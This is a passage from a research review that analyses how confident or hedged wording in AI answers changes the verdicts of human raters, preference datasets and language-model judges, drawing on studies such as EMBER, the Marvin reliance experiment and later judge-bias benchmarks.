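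### Why agreement and trust did not move

Park and colleagues conclude that confident tones "suppress scrutiny and inflate reliance". Their figures support the first claim better than the second, because agreement was slightly lower for confident chains than for neutral ones and trust was almost the same.

This is probably because participants could decide for themselves whether they found an action wrong. Whatever the tone, agreement averaged about 5 when the verdict matched the majority view and about 2.5 when it contradicted it. Wording did affect the harder task of finding flaws in the reasoning, which required participants to read each step and compare it with the image.

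The kind of error fits this account too. Confident tone lowered flagging for all three kinds, but most of all for omissions, by up to 10 points. A contradiction is there on the page, while a reader can notice an omission only by working out what the argument needed. Omissions were already the hardest errors to catch. When the verdict matched the majority view, readers flagged 31% of them, compared with 55% of contradictions and 51% of hallucinations. (Park and colleagues note that some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to mention.)

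Disagreement with the verdict had a larger effect than tone. Readers flagged an error in 4% of sound chains that reached the majority verdict and in 27% of those that reached the opposite one. For damaged chains, the averages were 46% and 69%. When readers disagreed with the verdict, they were much more willing to flag errors, whether or not the reasoning was sound (the signal detection criterion fell from about 0.9 to about 0.1), and less able to tell damaged chains from sound ones (sensitivity fell from about 1.6 to 1.1).

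### More lenient, or worse at spotting errors?

Confident wording could have made these readers less willing to flag any chain, or less able to tell flawed chains from sound ones. If they had become less willing, they would also have flagged fewer sound chains, but Park and colleagues report that rate only for all tones combined.

The published percentages suggest that the "detection" rates for each tone mix correct flags with false alarms. Park and colleagues describe these rates as averages over the three kinds of error (omissions, contradictions and hallucinations). The averages come to about 35% when the verdict matched the majority view and 59% when it didn't. But the rates for the three kinds of error alone average 46% and 69%, and they fall to 35% and 59% only when the sound chains are included.

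This matters less for chains with the majority verdict, where readers flagged sound reasoning only 4% of the time on average across the tones. A fall in false alarms can therefore explain only part of the 7-point drop, so confident wording did lead these readers to miss more real errors. If the groups were of equal size, flagging of damaged chains must have fallen by at least about 5 points.

For chains with the opposite verdict, the sound ones seem to have benefited too. The average drop across all four kinds of chain was 10.3 points, and Park and colleagues put the largest drop for any kind of damaged chain at about 10, so the sound chains must have dropped by slightly more than that. This points to greater leniency, but the inference is fragile because it relies on a rounded figure and on groups of about 33 readers, in which 11 points amounts to four people.

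Whether sensitivity also fell is unknown. Even complete figures might not have shown this for chains with the majority verdict, because if readers became uniformly more lenient, their false alarms might fall only from 4% to 2%, a difference of less than one person in a group of 33. Hosking and colleagues' results can't show it either, because they compare the overall rates of raters and researchers rather than their verdicts on each output.

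### Grading with the correct answer in view

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tests language-model judges and includes a small check with human raters. Nine proficient English speakers, recruited through a university's online community, each marked 100 answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect. Three saw the answers with strengtheners, three in plain wording and three with hedges. The correct answer appeared on the screen beside the model's. Raters were asked not to search for anything they didn't know and advised to spend 40 to 60 seconds on each question.

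Raters gave the right verdict on 87.3% of the strengthened answers, 87.3% of the plain ones and 87.0% of the hedged ones. Each wording received 300 verdicts, so the difference is a single verdict. The paper concludes that human graders judge by correctness and ignore the wording, unlike most of the language-model judges it tested.

Raters who can see a reference answer have little reason to rely on wording, but they still have to use judgment, which helps explain why these raters got about 13% wrong. One question asked who wrote "It's Gonna Take a Lot of Love". The reference answer was Neil Young, and the model answered that it was "confident" Randy Newman and Neil Young had co-written it. The rater has to decide whether an answer with the right name and an extra one is correct, and wording could still influence that decision.

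The experiment was also a weak test of whether raters miss more errors. Only 309 of the benchmark's 2,000 answers are wrong, so a random hundred would contain about 15 wrong answers, and a rater who passed everything would score about 85%. If strengtheners led each rater to miss three more errors, accuracy would fall by three points, but it wouldn't change if the rater also wrongly rejected three fewer correct answers. The paper reports only total accuracy, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

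Chance could also hide an effect. Even if all 300 verdicts for each wording were independent, the difference between two wordings would have a margin of error of about five points. The verdicts weren't independent, because a different group of only three people judged each wording. Three unusually careful raters in one group could have canceled out an effect of tone.

Agreement between raters did vary with wording. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.79 for plain answers, 0.74 for strengthened ones and 0.68 for hedged ones. Perhaps some raters treated openings such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" as a refusal, while others graded what came next. With three raters per group, the differences may equally reflect who was in each group.

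The researchers had people check only answers with a reference, because verdicts on their other task, which has no reference, would depend on each person's general knowledge. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of wording, but they therefore tested people only where wording should matter least.

### Does the ability to check explain the difference?

The three results fit together reasonably well if raters rely on tone when they can't check an answer. Tone had no visible effect on raters who could see the reference answer. Readers with their own opinion on a moral question didn't change it because of the model's tone, but they missed more flaws in its reasoning. The effect was largest among people who judged long outputs on assorted topics without a reference answer. In Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing experiment, free feedback on accuracy similarly weakened the influence of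 confidence.

The explanation needs one amendment, because Hosking and colleagues' raters could check claims using Google and were instructed to do so. Park and colleagues' readers could find a contradiction by rereading a few lines, and confident wording reduced how often they reported those as well. The experiments differ in how much effort a check took. Comparing two names takes almost no effort, but verifying every claim in a product description could take far longer than the raters were paid for.

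Other studies also suggest that people often don't check answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could use links and a search tool to verify a model's answers. Many used them even when no uncertainty was marked, because they already knew that AI systems make mistakes. But 21 participants who saw uncertainty marked verified nothing. How much people check seems to depend largely on prior experience, so the effect of wording could vary considerably between groups of raters.

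Raters who know the subject can find errors without a reference answer. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models* (unrelated to the similarly titled 2026 paper on reviewers), compared crowdsourced raters with experts. The experts were good but not perfect at finding factual errors. The crowd's judgments of accuracy gave short correct answers an Elo score of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors a score of 955. Elo scores turn the results of pairwise choices into a ranking, and under the usual formula an eight-point gap means picking the correct answer about 51% of the time. Raters who can barely tell right from wrong on content have little basis for doubting an answer that sounds confident.

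People can overrate a model even on common subjects. UC Irvine (2025) describes an experiment in which 301 participants each saw 40 questions, ranging from high school to professional level, and estimated how likely a model's answers were to be correct. With the model's default explanations, they consistently overestimated how reliable the answers were. The experiment doesn't show how much of this comes from wording, but it does show that people without a reference tend to trust the answers too much to begin with.

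Wording that expresses doubt can counter that tendency. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers used first-person hedges like the one in the title, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis linked the improvement to participants following fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Participants were answering questions rather than grading, but accepting a wrong answer is the same mistake in both tasks.

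Hedges had a clear effect in that experiment and almost none in Park and colleagues', perhaps because the hedges differed. A first-person hedge like "I'm not sure, but" casts doubt on the whole answer, while a "might" inside one step of an argument is easy to overlook, especially when the neutral version of that step already contains "likely".

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* comes closest to testing wording and checking side by side. Participants saw the history of a puzzle task and rated, from 0 to 100, whether an AI partner had placed a piece correctly. The average rating was 77.6 when the partner's messages were generic, 67.3 when they described the placement in more detail, and 56.1 when hedges marked the wrong placements. Participants who could see the board averaged 53.7, which suggests that ratings based on generic messages were far too high.

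The description alone accounted for almost half of the drop from 77.6 to 56.1. An experiment that adds a hedge and some explanation together would therefore overstate the hedge's effect. These hedges also appeared only on wrong placements, so the rest of the drop reflects both a reaction to doubtful wording and the effect of the information the hedges carried.

None of these experiments varied the wording of both right and wrong answers, with and without a reference, while counting missed errors separately from false alarms. An experiment that did would show directly whether a reference keeps tone from swaying raters, and whether tone makes them more lenient or less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the flagging of wrong answers from 50% to 40%, it would need nearly 400 verdicts on them for each wording, compared with about 45 in the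 human check of EMBER.

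## Do people respond to strong claims or to missing hedges?

An answer can sound confident because it contains a strengthener or because it contains no hedge. Hosking and colleagues' raters readily passed assertive outputs, but those outputs probably differed from the cautious ones in both ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more. The distinction matters in practice because models usually write plain statements. When Zhou and colleagues asked models questions without requesting any expression of certainty, at most about 5% of the answers contained a hedge or a strengthener.

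### Judging an answer by its opening words

Zhou and colleagues tested all three kinds of wording on 25 people in the United States. Each participant saw 106 questions about national capitals, taken from the hardest on a trivia website so that few people would know the answers. Below each question was the beginning of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's...", without the answer. Participants had to decide from this wording alone whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

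People relied on Marvin 89.4% of the time after a strengthener, 86.3% after a plain opening and 9.5% after a hedge. Compared with plain wording, a strengthener raised reliance by three points and a hedge lowered it by 77. The rates for individual phrases show where reliance dropped, but each is based on about 25 people, so one person changes a rate by four points.

| Opening words | Participants who relied on the answer |
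|---|---|
| "I'm extremely confident it's" | 100% |
| "It's definitely" | 96% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| Plain statements (average) | 86% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

Participants were much less willing to rely on an answer that opened with "I'm pretty sure" than on one with no comment, even though the phrase sounds like a claim to knowledge. Most of the openings the researchers counted as hedges combined a disclaimer with "maybe", so the 9.5% average describes reactions to emphatic doubt. Milder qualifications had smaller but still large effects.

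Zhou and colleagues conclude that people take a missing hedge as a sign of certainty. This fits Benton and van Elswyk's account of assertion, in which stating something flatly commits the speaker to it. But the experiment measured reliance, not how certain Marvin seemed. Participants may have trusted Marvin by default and stopped only when something warned them. Under either explanation, people would accept an unhedged wrong answer, but default trust should be weaker among people who expect AI systems to make mistakes.

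The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of hedges, because participants saw many phrases in a row, had nothing else to distinguish one reply from another, and faced no penalty for a bad choice. Later versions of the game added points and feedback, and participants adjusted to how Marvin used the phrases. The experiment could also understate the effect of strengtheners. Participants already relied on 86% of replies with plain openings, so a strengthener could add at most 14 percentage points.

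### The same choice in other languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave a similar task to bilingual participants who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 participants for each pair of languages. Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. The openings included strong, moderate and weak expressions of certainty that models had produced, as well as plain openings that the researchers wrote.

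Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on strengthened ones. In the Marvin experiment, people relied slightly more on strengthened answers, so it is unclear which of the two they rely on more. The bilingual participants relied on English strengtheners 66% of the time, compared with 89% for Marvin's. But people in both experiments relied on strengthened answers more than on hedged ones.

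Participants relied on plain statements somewhat less in French and German than in English. In Japanese, they relied more on answers with any expression of certainty or doubt, including hedges. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, and 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt in Japanese were weak ones. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people discount hedges they expect. A phrase that warns an English reader may therefore seem merely polite to a Japanese reader.

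### What raters chose in preference data

Choosing whether to rely on an answer or look something up is different from grading. Zhou and colleagues looked for evidence about raters in four public datasets used to train a reward model. Each dataset contains pairs of texts, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The researchers expected to find more strengtheners in the chosen texts but found slightly fewer.

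| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | How often a text with this wording was the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

The last column follows from the other two, because every pair has one chosen and one rejected text. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters have a bias against hedges but none in favor of certainty. The counts fit the lack of a bias toward certainty well, but a specific bias against hedges is harder to defend, since texts with strengtheners did almost as badly as texts with hedges.

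In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones, and hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. If wording alone decided the choices, hedged and strengthened texts should roughly tie, but raters chose hedged texts 8% less often than strengthened ones. Chance or differences in content must explain part of the result.

Differences in content could explain all of the disadvantage for hedges. Among the unprompted answers that Sadi and colleagues collected, 64.0% of the hedged ones were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the others. Suppose a rater compares one hedged and one unhedged answer with those error rates and ignores the wording. If only one answer is right, the rater picks it, and otherwise the rater tosses a coin. That rater would choose the hedged answer 38% of the time. The raters in the datasets chose hedged texts more often than that, so a preference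 for accuracy could produce a larger gap than the one Zhou and colleagues found. The comparison doesn't show that the raters liked hedges, because they were reading different texts from different models.

Some hedged texts may also have failed to answer the question. The most common hedges that Zhou and colleagues found in models' answers include "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer". If they searched the datasets for the same phrases, some of the rejected texts were probably refusals, and a rater who prefers an answer to a refusal isn't necessarily penalizing doubt. One of the four datasets is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", which suggests its choices may not have come from human raters.

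### The same answer with and without a hedge

The medical experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But…* avoids these problems because the answers differed only in their opening words. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could use any source they liked. One group worked without AI, and three saw responses adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which were right on four questions and wrong on four. In one of these three groups, every response began with a plain "Yes" or "No". In the other two, a random half of the responses began with a hedge instead, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

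| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain responses only | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person group differed from the plain group by a statistically significant amount, but the impersonal group did not. The researchers conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance, recommends first-person hedges based on this study, but also advises designers to test them with their own users because such measures can backfire.

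The evidence that hedging reduces agreement is stronger than the evidence that one form of hedge works better than another. In one group, impersonal hedges reduced agreement from 84.7% for unhedged responses to 70.9% for hedged ones. In the other, first-person hedges reduced it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that chance could explain. In a direct comparison, the two groups differed significantly only in how much participants wanted to use the system, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones.

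Perhaps a first-person hedge lowers people's opinion of the whole system, including its unhedged answers, while an impersonal hedge mainly makes them doubt the answer it introduces. Participants' explanations lend this some support. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Gaertig and Simmons found a similar difference with human advisers, who were rated lower when they expressed doubt about their own judgment.

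The hedges appeared at random on right and wrong responses, so participants couldn't use them to identify which responses to doubt, but the hedges could make participants less lenient. An exploratory analysis reports accuracy separately for right and wrong responses. If we count rejecting the AI's answer as flagging it, we can use those figures for a rough signal detection calculation.

| Response | Wrong responses rejected | Right responses rejected | d′ | c |
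|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| First-person group, hedge | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In both groups the criterion fell, which means participants accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, and sensitivity didn't improve. Hedges still raised accuracy because the AI was wrong half the time and participants agreed with it far too often. On these figures, the same random first-person hedges would lower accuracy if the AI were wrong on fewer than about a quarter of questions, and the impersonal ones would if it were wrong on fewer than about 43%.

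Part of the benefit came from participants checking other sources. They reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the responses with a first-person hedge and 23.0% of the unhedged responses in the same group. Being able to search and to read a full response with links may also explain why a hedge changed agreement by only 6 to 14 points here but changed reliance by 77 points in the Marvin experiment.

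### Why confident tone mattered in other experiments

Park and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, since confident wording reduced flagging and hedges made little difference. But their neutral version already contained mild hedges such as "likely". In the Marvin experiment, 68% of participants relied on answers that began "It is likely it's", 86% on answers with plain openings and 96% on answers that began "It's definitely". If Park and colleagues' readers reacted similarly, most of the difference between the neutral and confident versions would come from removing "likely" rather than adding "definitely". This doesn't explain why "might" and "perhaps" made no further difference.

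Hosking and colleagues' raters flagged fewer factual errors in assertive outputs than in outputs with no style instruction, which is harder to attribute to missing hedges alone. But the outputs with no style instruction may have contained some hedges, and the assertive instruction asked for persuasive and authoritative writing, which can change far more than the number of strengtheners.

Strengtheners may therefore help an answer in some settings, but comparisons with truly plain wording show little evidence of this. Zhou and colleagues found a gain of three points, while Rathi and colleagues report more reliance on plain statements than on strengthened ones. The human check of EMBER found no difference when raters could see the correct answer. The penalty for hedges is better established and also appears in some language-model judges and in a reward model.

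### How a plain wrong answer passes

The medical experiment shows how little a wrong answer needs. When the AI's wrong response began with a plain "Yes" or "No", participants in the plain group gave the same wrong answer 67% of the time. People working without the AI gave it 35% of the time. The response made no claim to be certain, yet it nearly doubled the rate of error. (It did include links to sources, which may have made it more convincing.)

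Participants were less likely to accept wrong answers that contained a hedge, but they still accepted 48% of those with a first-person hedge and 52% of those with an impersonal one. About three-quarters of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected contained no hedge, so removing every "definitely" and "I'm certain" from a model's answers would leave most of its errors looking just as acceptable.

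*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes that people can usually judge a model's confidence only from its language. When the model's internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than readers can, the paper calls the difference a "discrimination gap". Plain wording helps create this gap because a model may write "It's Port Vila" when it is 95% confident and "It's Luganville" when it is 55% confident, in the same style.

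A model can warn readers about uncertainty without adding a hedge to the sentence. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares verbal expressions of confidence with percentages and category labels, and notes that researchers don't yet know how these styles shape people's perceptions of chatbots. One advantage of labels is that a model could attach one to every answer, so it would no longer be normal for an answer to give no indication of its certainty.

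## Do language-model judges mark hedged answers down?

People become much less willing to rely on an answer that opens with an emphatic hedge. Language-model judges have also marked hedged answers down, but the size of the penalty varies widely. In one test, a judge's acceptance rate for right answers fell by 47 percentage points when the answers contained a hedge. In another, a different judge accepted hedged and assertive right answers equally often. The penalty depends heavily on the judge, the kind of hedge, and whether the judge grades one answer or chooses between two.

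### Hedges on single answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reported the first measurements in 2024, using the EMBER benchmark. Its researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each answer once with a strengthener and once with a hedge. The phrases came from the 20 most common strengtheners and 20 most common hedges in Zhou and colleagues' counts, and the more common ones appeared more often.

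Five judges then graded the answers one at a time with the reference answer in view, replying only "Yes" or "No". GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's right answers in plain wording, but only 73.7% when they contained a hedge. With hedges, it also rejected more of the wrong answers, 88.6% instead of 82.1%. The table shows how each judge graded GPT-4's 844 right and 156 wrong answers, first in plain wording and then with hedges. The last two columns give sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c), calculated from these percentages.

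| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 46.8% → 87.2% | 1.6 → 1.1 | 0.86 → −0.60 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 67.9% → 76.2% | 2.1 → 2.1 | 0.58 → 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 85.3% → 89.8% | 2.0 → 2.0 | −0.06 → −0.26 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% → 88.5% | 86.5% → 88.5% | 2.5 → 2.4 | 0.14 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 82.1% → 88.6% | 2.4 → 1.8 | 0.27 → −0.29 |

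The paper probably misreports GPT-4-turbo as an exception that preferred answers with hedges or strengtheners. The appendix gives separate results for the two sets of questions, and combining them produces the figures above. The main results give the same figures for GPT-4-turbo but swap those for right and wrong answers. On the corrected figures, GPT-4-turbo also became slightly stricter with GPT-4's hedged answers.

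GPT-4o, for example, rejected 82.1% of the plain wrong answers and 7.3% of the plain right ones, which correspond to z-scores of 0.92 and −1.45. The difference between the z-scores gives a d′ of about 2.4, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives a c of about 0.27. When the answers were hedged, the z-scores were 1.21 and −0.63, so d′ fell to about 1.8 and c to −0.29. With hedges, GPT-4o therefore leaned towards rejection instead of acceptance and was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

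Hedges made the judges stricter more consistently than they reduced sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. All five judges became stricter, but only GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B clearly lost sensitivity, and GPT-4o's loss depended on which system had written the answers. When GPT-4o graded the Bing chatbot's answers, hedges lowered its acceptance of right answers from 88.9% to 82.3% and raised its rejection of wrong ones from 84.3% to 89.5%. Its sensitivity (d′) was about 2.2 with or without hedges.

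Hedges made GPT-4o stricter, and because most of GPT-4's answers were right, its share of correct verdicts on them fell from 91% to 76%. The same reactions to hedges would have improved its accuracy only if about three-quarters of the answers had been wrong.

Strengtheners did not give wrong answers a comparable advantage. GPT-4o rejected 83.3% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they contained a strengthener, slightly more than in plain wording. Llama-3-8B's rejection rate rose from 46.8% in plain wording to 61.6% with a strengthener. As in the human experiments, wrong answers did about as well, or better, without any wording about certainty.

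### Which hedges the judges saw

Many of EMBER's hedges express more doubt than "I think". "I cannot say for certain", "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "I don't know" make up 25% of all its hedges. Another 7% are "seems unlikely", which can turn a claim into a denial if the rewriting model places it badly.

A judge might treat "I don't know, but it's Port Vila" as a refusal. That would be a mistake under the usual scoring rules, but a different one from marking an answer down for expressing mild doubt. Hedges made GPT-4o switch from accepting to rejecting 19.4% of GPT-4's right answers, so phrases that resemble refusals could in principle account for the whole change. EMBER doesn't report results for each phrase, so this explanation is untested.

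The results on easier questions fit the explanation. On the half of the benchmark that came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-4o accepted 98.4% of GPT-4's right answers when they were worded plainly and 76.7% when they were hedged. GPT-4o could evidently match answers to the reference easily, so the hedges seem to have changed what it counted as correct.

### Hedged right answers against confident wrong ones

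EMBER also contains 823 instructions, such as converting seconds to milliseconds, each with one right and one wrong response. GPT-4o, prompted to make the errors plausible, wrote both responses and then added hedges and strengtheners in every combination. The judges had to pick the correct response without a reference answer. They saw each pair in both orders, since some judges favor whichever response comes first. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

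| Judge | Both plain | Right hedged, wrong strengthened | Right hedged, wrong plain | Right plain, wrong strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 52.2% | 46.8% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 75.8% | 72.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 63.4% | 58.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 88.8% | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.3% | 88.3% | 95.1% |

Every judge did worse when the right response contained a hedge and the wrong one a strengthener. Llama-3-8B did little better than chance, while GPT-4o lost only three points. The strengthener didn't make these pairs difficult, since all five judges did even worse when the hedged right response was paired with a plain wrong one. They did better than usual when a plain right response was paired with a strengthened wrong one.

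Stronger judges were less affected by hedges overall, but the ranking changed with the task. GPT-4o was the least affected when comparing pairs of answers, yet when the judges graded GPT-4's answers one at a time, hedges hurt its performance far more than Llama-3-70B's. A judge's overall ability therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will treat hedges in a particular format.

The researchers then tried a comparison closer to ordinary benchmarking, in which both responses, or neither, could be right. Llama-3-70B judged responses from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, against those from a weaker one, such as GPT-3.5-turbo. When both were plainly worded, it preferred the stronger model's response 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to only the stronger model's responses, that rate fell to 22.8%.

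That drop of 36 points is more than twice the 16.5 points that Llama-3-70B lost when the right response contained a hedge and the wrong one did not. Some of the new pairs presumably contained two acceptable responses, so the judge had little besides the hedging to separate them. A model taught to hedge could therefore fall far down a ranking even though its answers were no less accurate.

### Warnings and written reasoning

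When Llama-3-70B judged pairs with a hedged right response and a plain wrong one, a one-sentence warning that expressions of certainty or doubt "may be deceiving" raised its accuracy only from 72.0% to 74.1%. Asking it to write out its reasoning before deciding raised accuracy to 87.1%.

The paper reports that both methods made judges more robust, but its figures for single answers don't support that for reasoning. When the judge reasoned first, hedges lowered its acceptance of GPT-4's right answers from 93.6% to 80.0%, a fall of 13.6 points, compared with three points without reasoning. Sensitivity also fell, from about 2.3 to 1.8. Reasoning probably helps with pairs because the judge can work out the answer itself. When the judge already has the reference answer, reasoning may mainly help it find grounds to reject a hedged answer.

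### A penalty that disappeared

Later papers often cite EMBER's result as an established bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which studies judges that can gather their own evidence, lists penalizing uncertainty among judges' known weaknesses. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) makes the stronger claim that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong, but describes the size of the effect only as "variable".

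*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. It began with a pilot of 80 items, based on five factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). GPT-4o-mini, the judge, accepted 19 of the 20 right answers in assertive wording (95%) and 12 of the 20 in hedged wording (60%). The penalty looked severe, but the sample was small.

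When Datta and Baitalik read the errors, they found that some Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could have misread them. They rewrote the sentence templates, added automatic checks for faults, and expanded the benchmark to 320 questions. Each question appeared in four language varieties, in assertive and hedged wording, with a right and a wrong answer, making 5,120 items. The judge then accepted 99.84% of assertive right answers and 99.92% of hedged ones. Seven of its ten remaining errors were unrelated to hedging and arose because the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong answer when the reference was "Moon".

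The repair may not fully explain the difference, because the final benchmark also contained 64 times as many questions. The result also doesn't show that EMBER's penalty was an artifact, because EMBER's researchers checked their rewritten answers by hand, and those answers were all in English. Datta and Baitalik used hedges like "I think" and "probably", while EMBER's hedges included "I don't know". People in Zhou and colleagues' experiment reacted far less to "I think" than to "I'm not sure". Judges may react similarly, but neither benchmark tests mild and strong hedges on the same answers.

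### Assertiveness as a tie-breaker

Datta and Baitalik also had the judge compare pairs of answers, again showing it the reference. It could choose the more correct answer or declare a tie.

| Pair (1,280 of each) | Chose assertive answer | Chose hedged answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged right, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

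When both answers were right, the judge chose the assertive one over the hedged one almost every time, even though it accepted both when it saw them separately. But it chose an assertive wrong answer over a hedged right one only twice in 1,280 attempts.

But the judge declared a tie in 89% of pairs where both answers were wrong. The reference answer may explain this. If the reference reads "Port Vila", then "It's Port Vila" resembles it more closely than "I think it's Port Vila" does, but neither the assertive nor the hedged version of "Luganville" resembles it. Datta and Baitalik acknowledge that assertive answers may simply fit the format of short factual questions better.

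Preferring the assertive answer can also be reasonable when both answers are right, because the assertive one is arguably more useful. By the same reasoning, a hedged wrong answer is better than an assertive wrong one. But when this judge did choose between two wrong answers, it picked the assertive one in 79% of cases, so it wasn't rewarding well-placed confidence.

The experiment covers one judge, one prompt and easy facts. Other judges may treat the same hedge differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows such differences in judgements of quality in general. In that study, 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. Even when two judges preferred different responses, they agreed on 85.9% of individual attribute comparisons (leaving out two judges that strongly favored one position). They differed mainly in how much each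 attribute counted towards the final choice. Two judges could therefore agree that one answer expresses more doubt but disagree about whether that makes it worse.

### Newer judges and assertive falsehoods

More recently, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A language model rewrote the wrong answers assertively and the right ones tentatively, so a judge that favored assertive wording would choose the wrong answer. Three judges chose between them without a reference answer.

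| Judge | Standard prompt | With a warning about confident tone | After reviewing its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in only five of the 500 pairs, while the two smaller models did so in 38 and 36. The highest score on a comparable EMBER task was GPT-4o's 90.3%. The two benchmarks use different questions, so the gap doesn't measure progress. Still, Opus's result shows that a capable judge can almost completely disregard confident wording on questions of this kind.

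Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the original, unmodified answers, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors were due to wording. The warning halved the smaller judges' errors without giving them any facts, which suggests that tone caused some of the mistakes. But the warning could also have helped by making the judges mark down any confident answer, since the hedged answer was right in every pair. Pairs with a confident right answer and a hedged wrong one would have shown whether the judges were overcorrecting in this way.

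The rewriting may also have added less hedging than intended. In the published example, the supposedly hedged answer states that "nothing in particular" happens to hair and fingernails after death, which contains no hedge. The competing answer calls their growth after death "an indisputable fact". EMBER's judges did better on pairs of this type, with a plain right answer and a strengthened wrong one, than on pairs in which both answers were plain. Yin and colleagues checked 50 of the rewritten examples and judged them natural, but they don't report how many contained a hedge.

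Fabricated evidence misled the judges much more than tone did. In a second test, Yin and colleagues added invented citations to wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 then chose correctly 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is about chance. A judge can't easily check a citation, so relying on one is more understandable than relying on the word "indisputable". At least one right answer in this test also ended with "not totally sure though", so hedging may have contributed to the errors.

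*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) also varied tone and content together. One copy of a model explained the right answer neutrally, another argued forcefully for a falsehood, and a third judged between them. In tests of five fairly small models, the judge sometimes chose the falsehood, often with high reported confidence. But the persuasive copy could also use emotional appeals and invent supporting reasons, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of confident wording.

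### Tone in the judges' explanations

Auditors often read a judge's explanation of its verdict, and they could spot the problem if the explanation openly credited an answer for sounding sure. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether assertive wording changes the explanation along with the verdict. They gave five small open judges a document and two summaries with essentially the same content, then rewrote one summary to sound more assertive.

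The study compared three judging procedures. In the first, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, it had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, it wrote notes on those criteria, quoting the texts, then had to base its scores and verdict on the notes alone. The table gives the range across the five judges.

| Procedure | Rise in choices of the assertive summary | Explanations whose language favored it |
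|---|---|---|
| Verdict with explanation | 4–11 points | 48–67% |
| Criteria considered first | 8–14 points | 50–70% |
| Quoted evidence first | 0–2 points | 18–26% |

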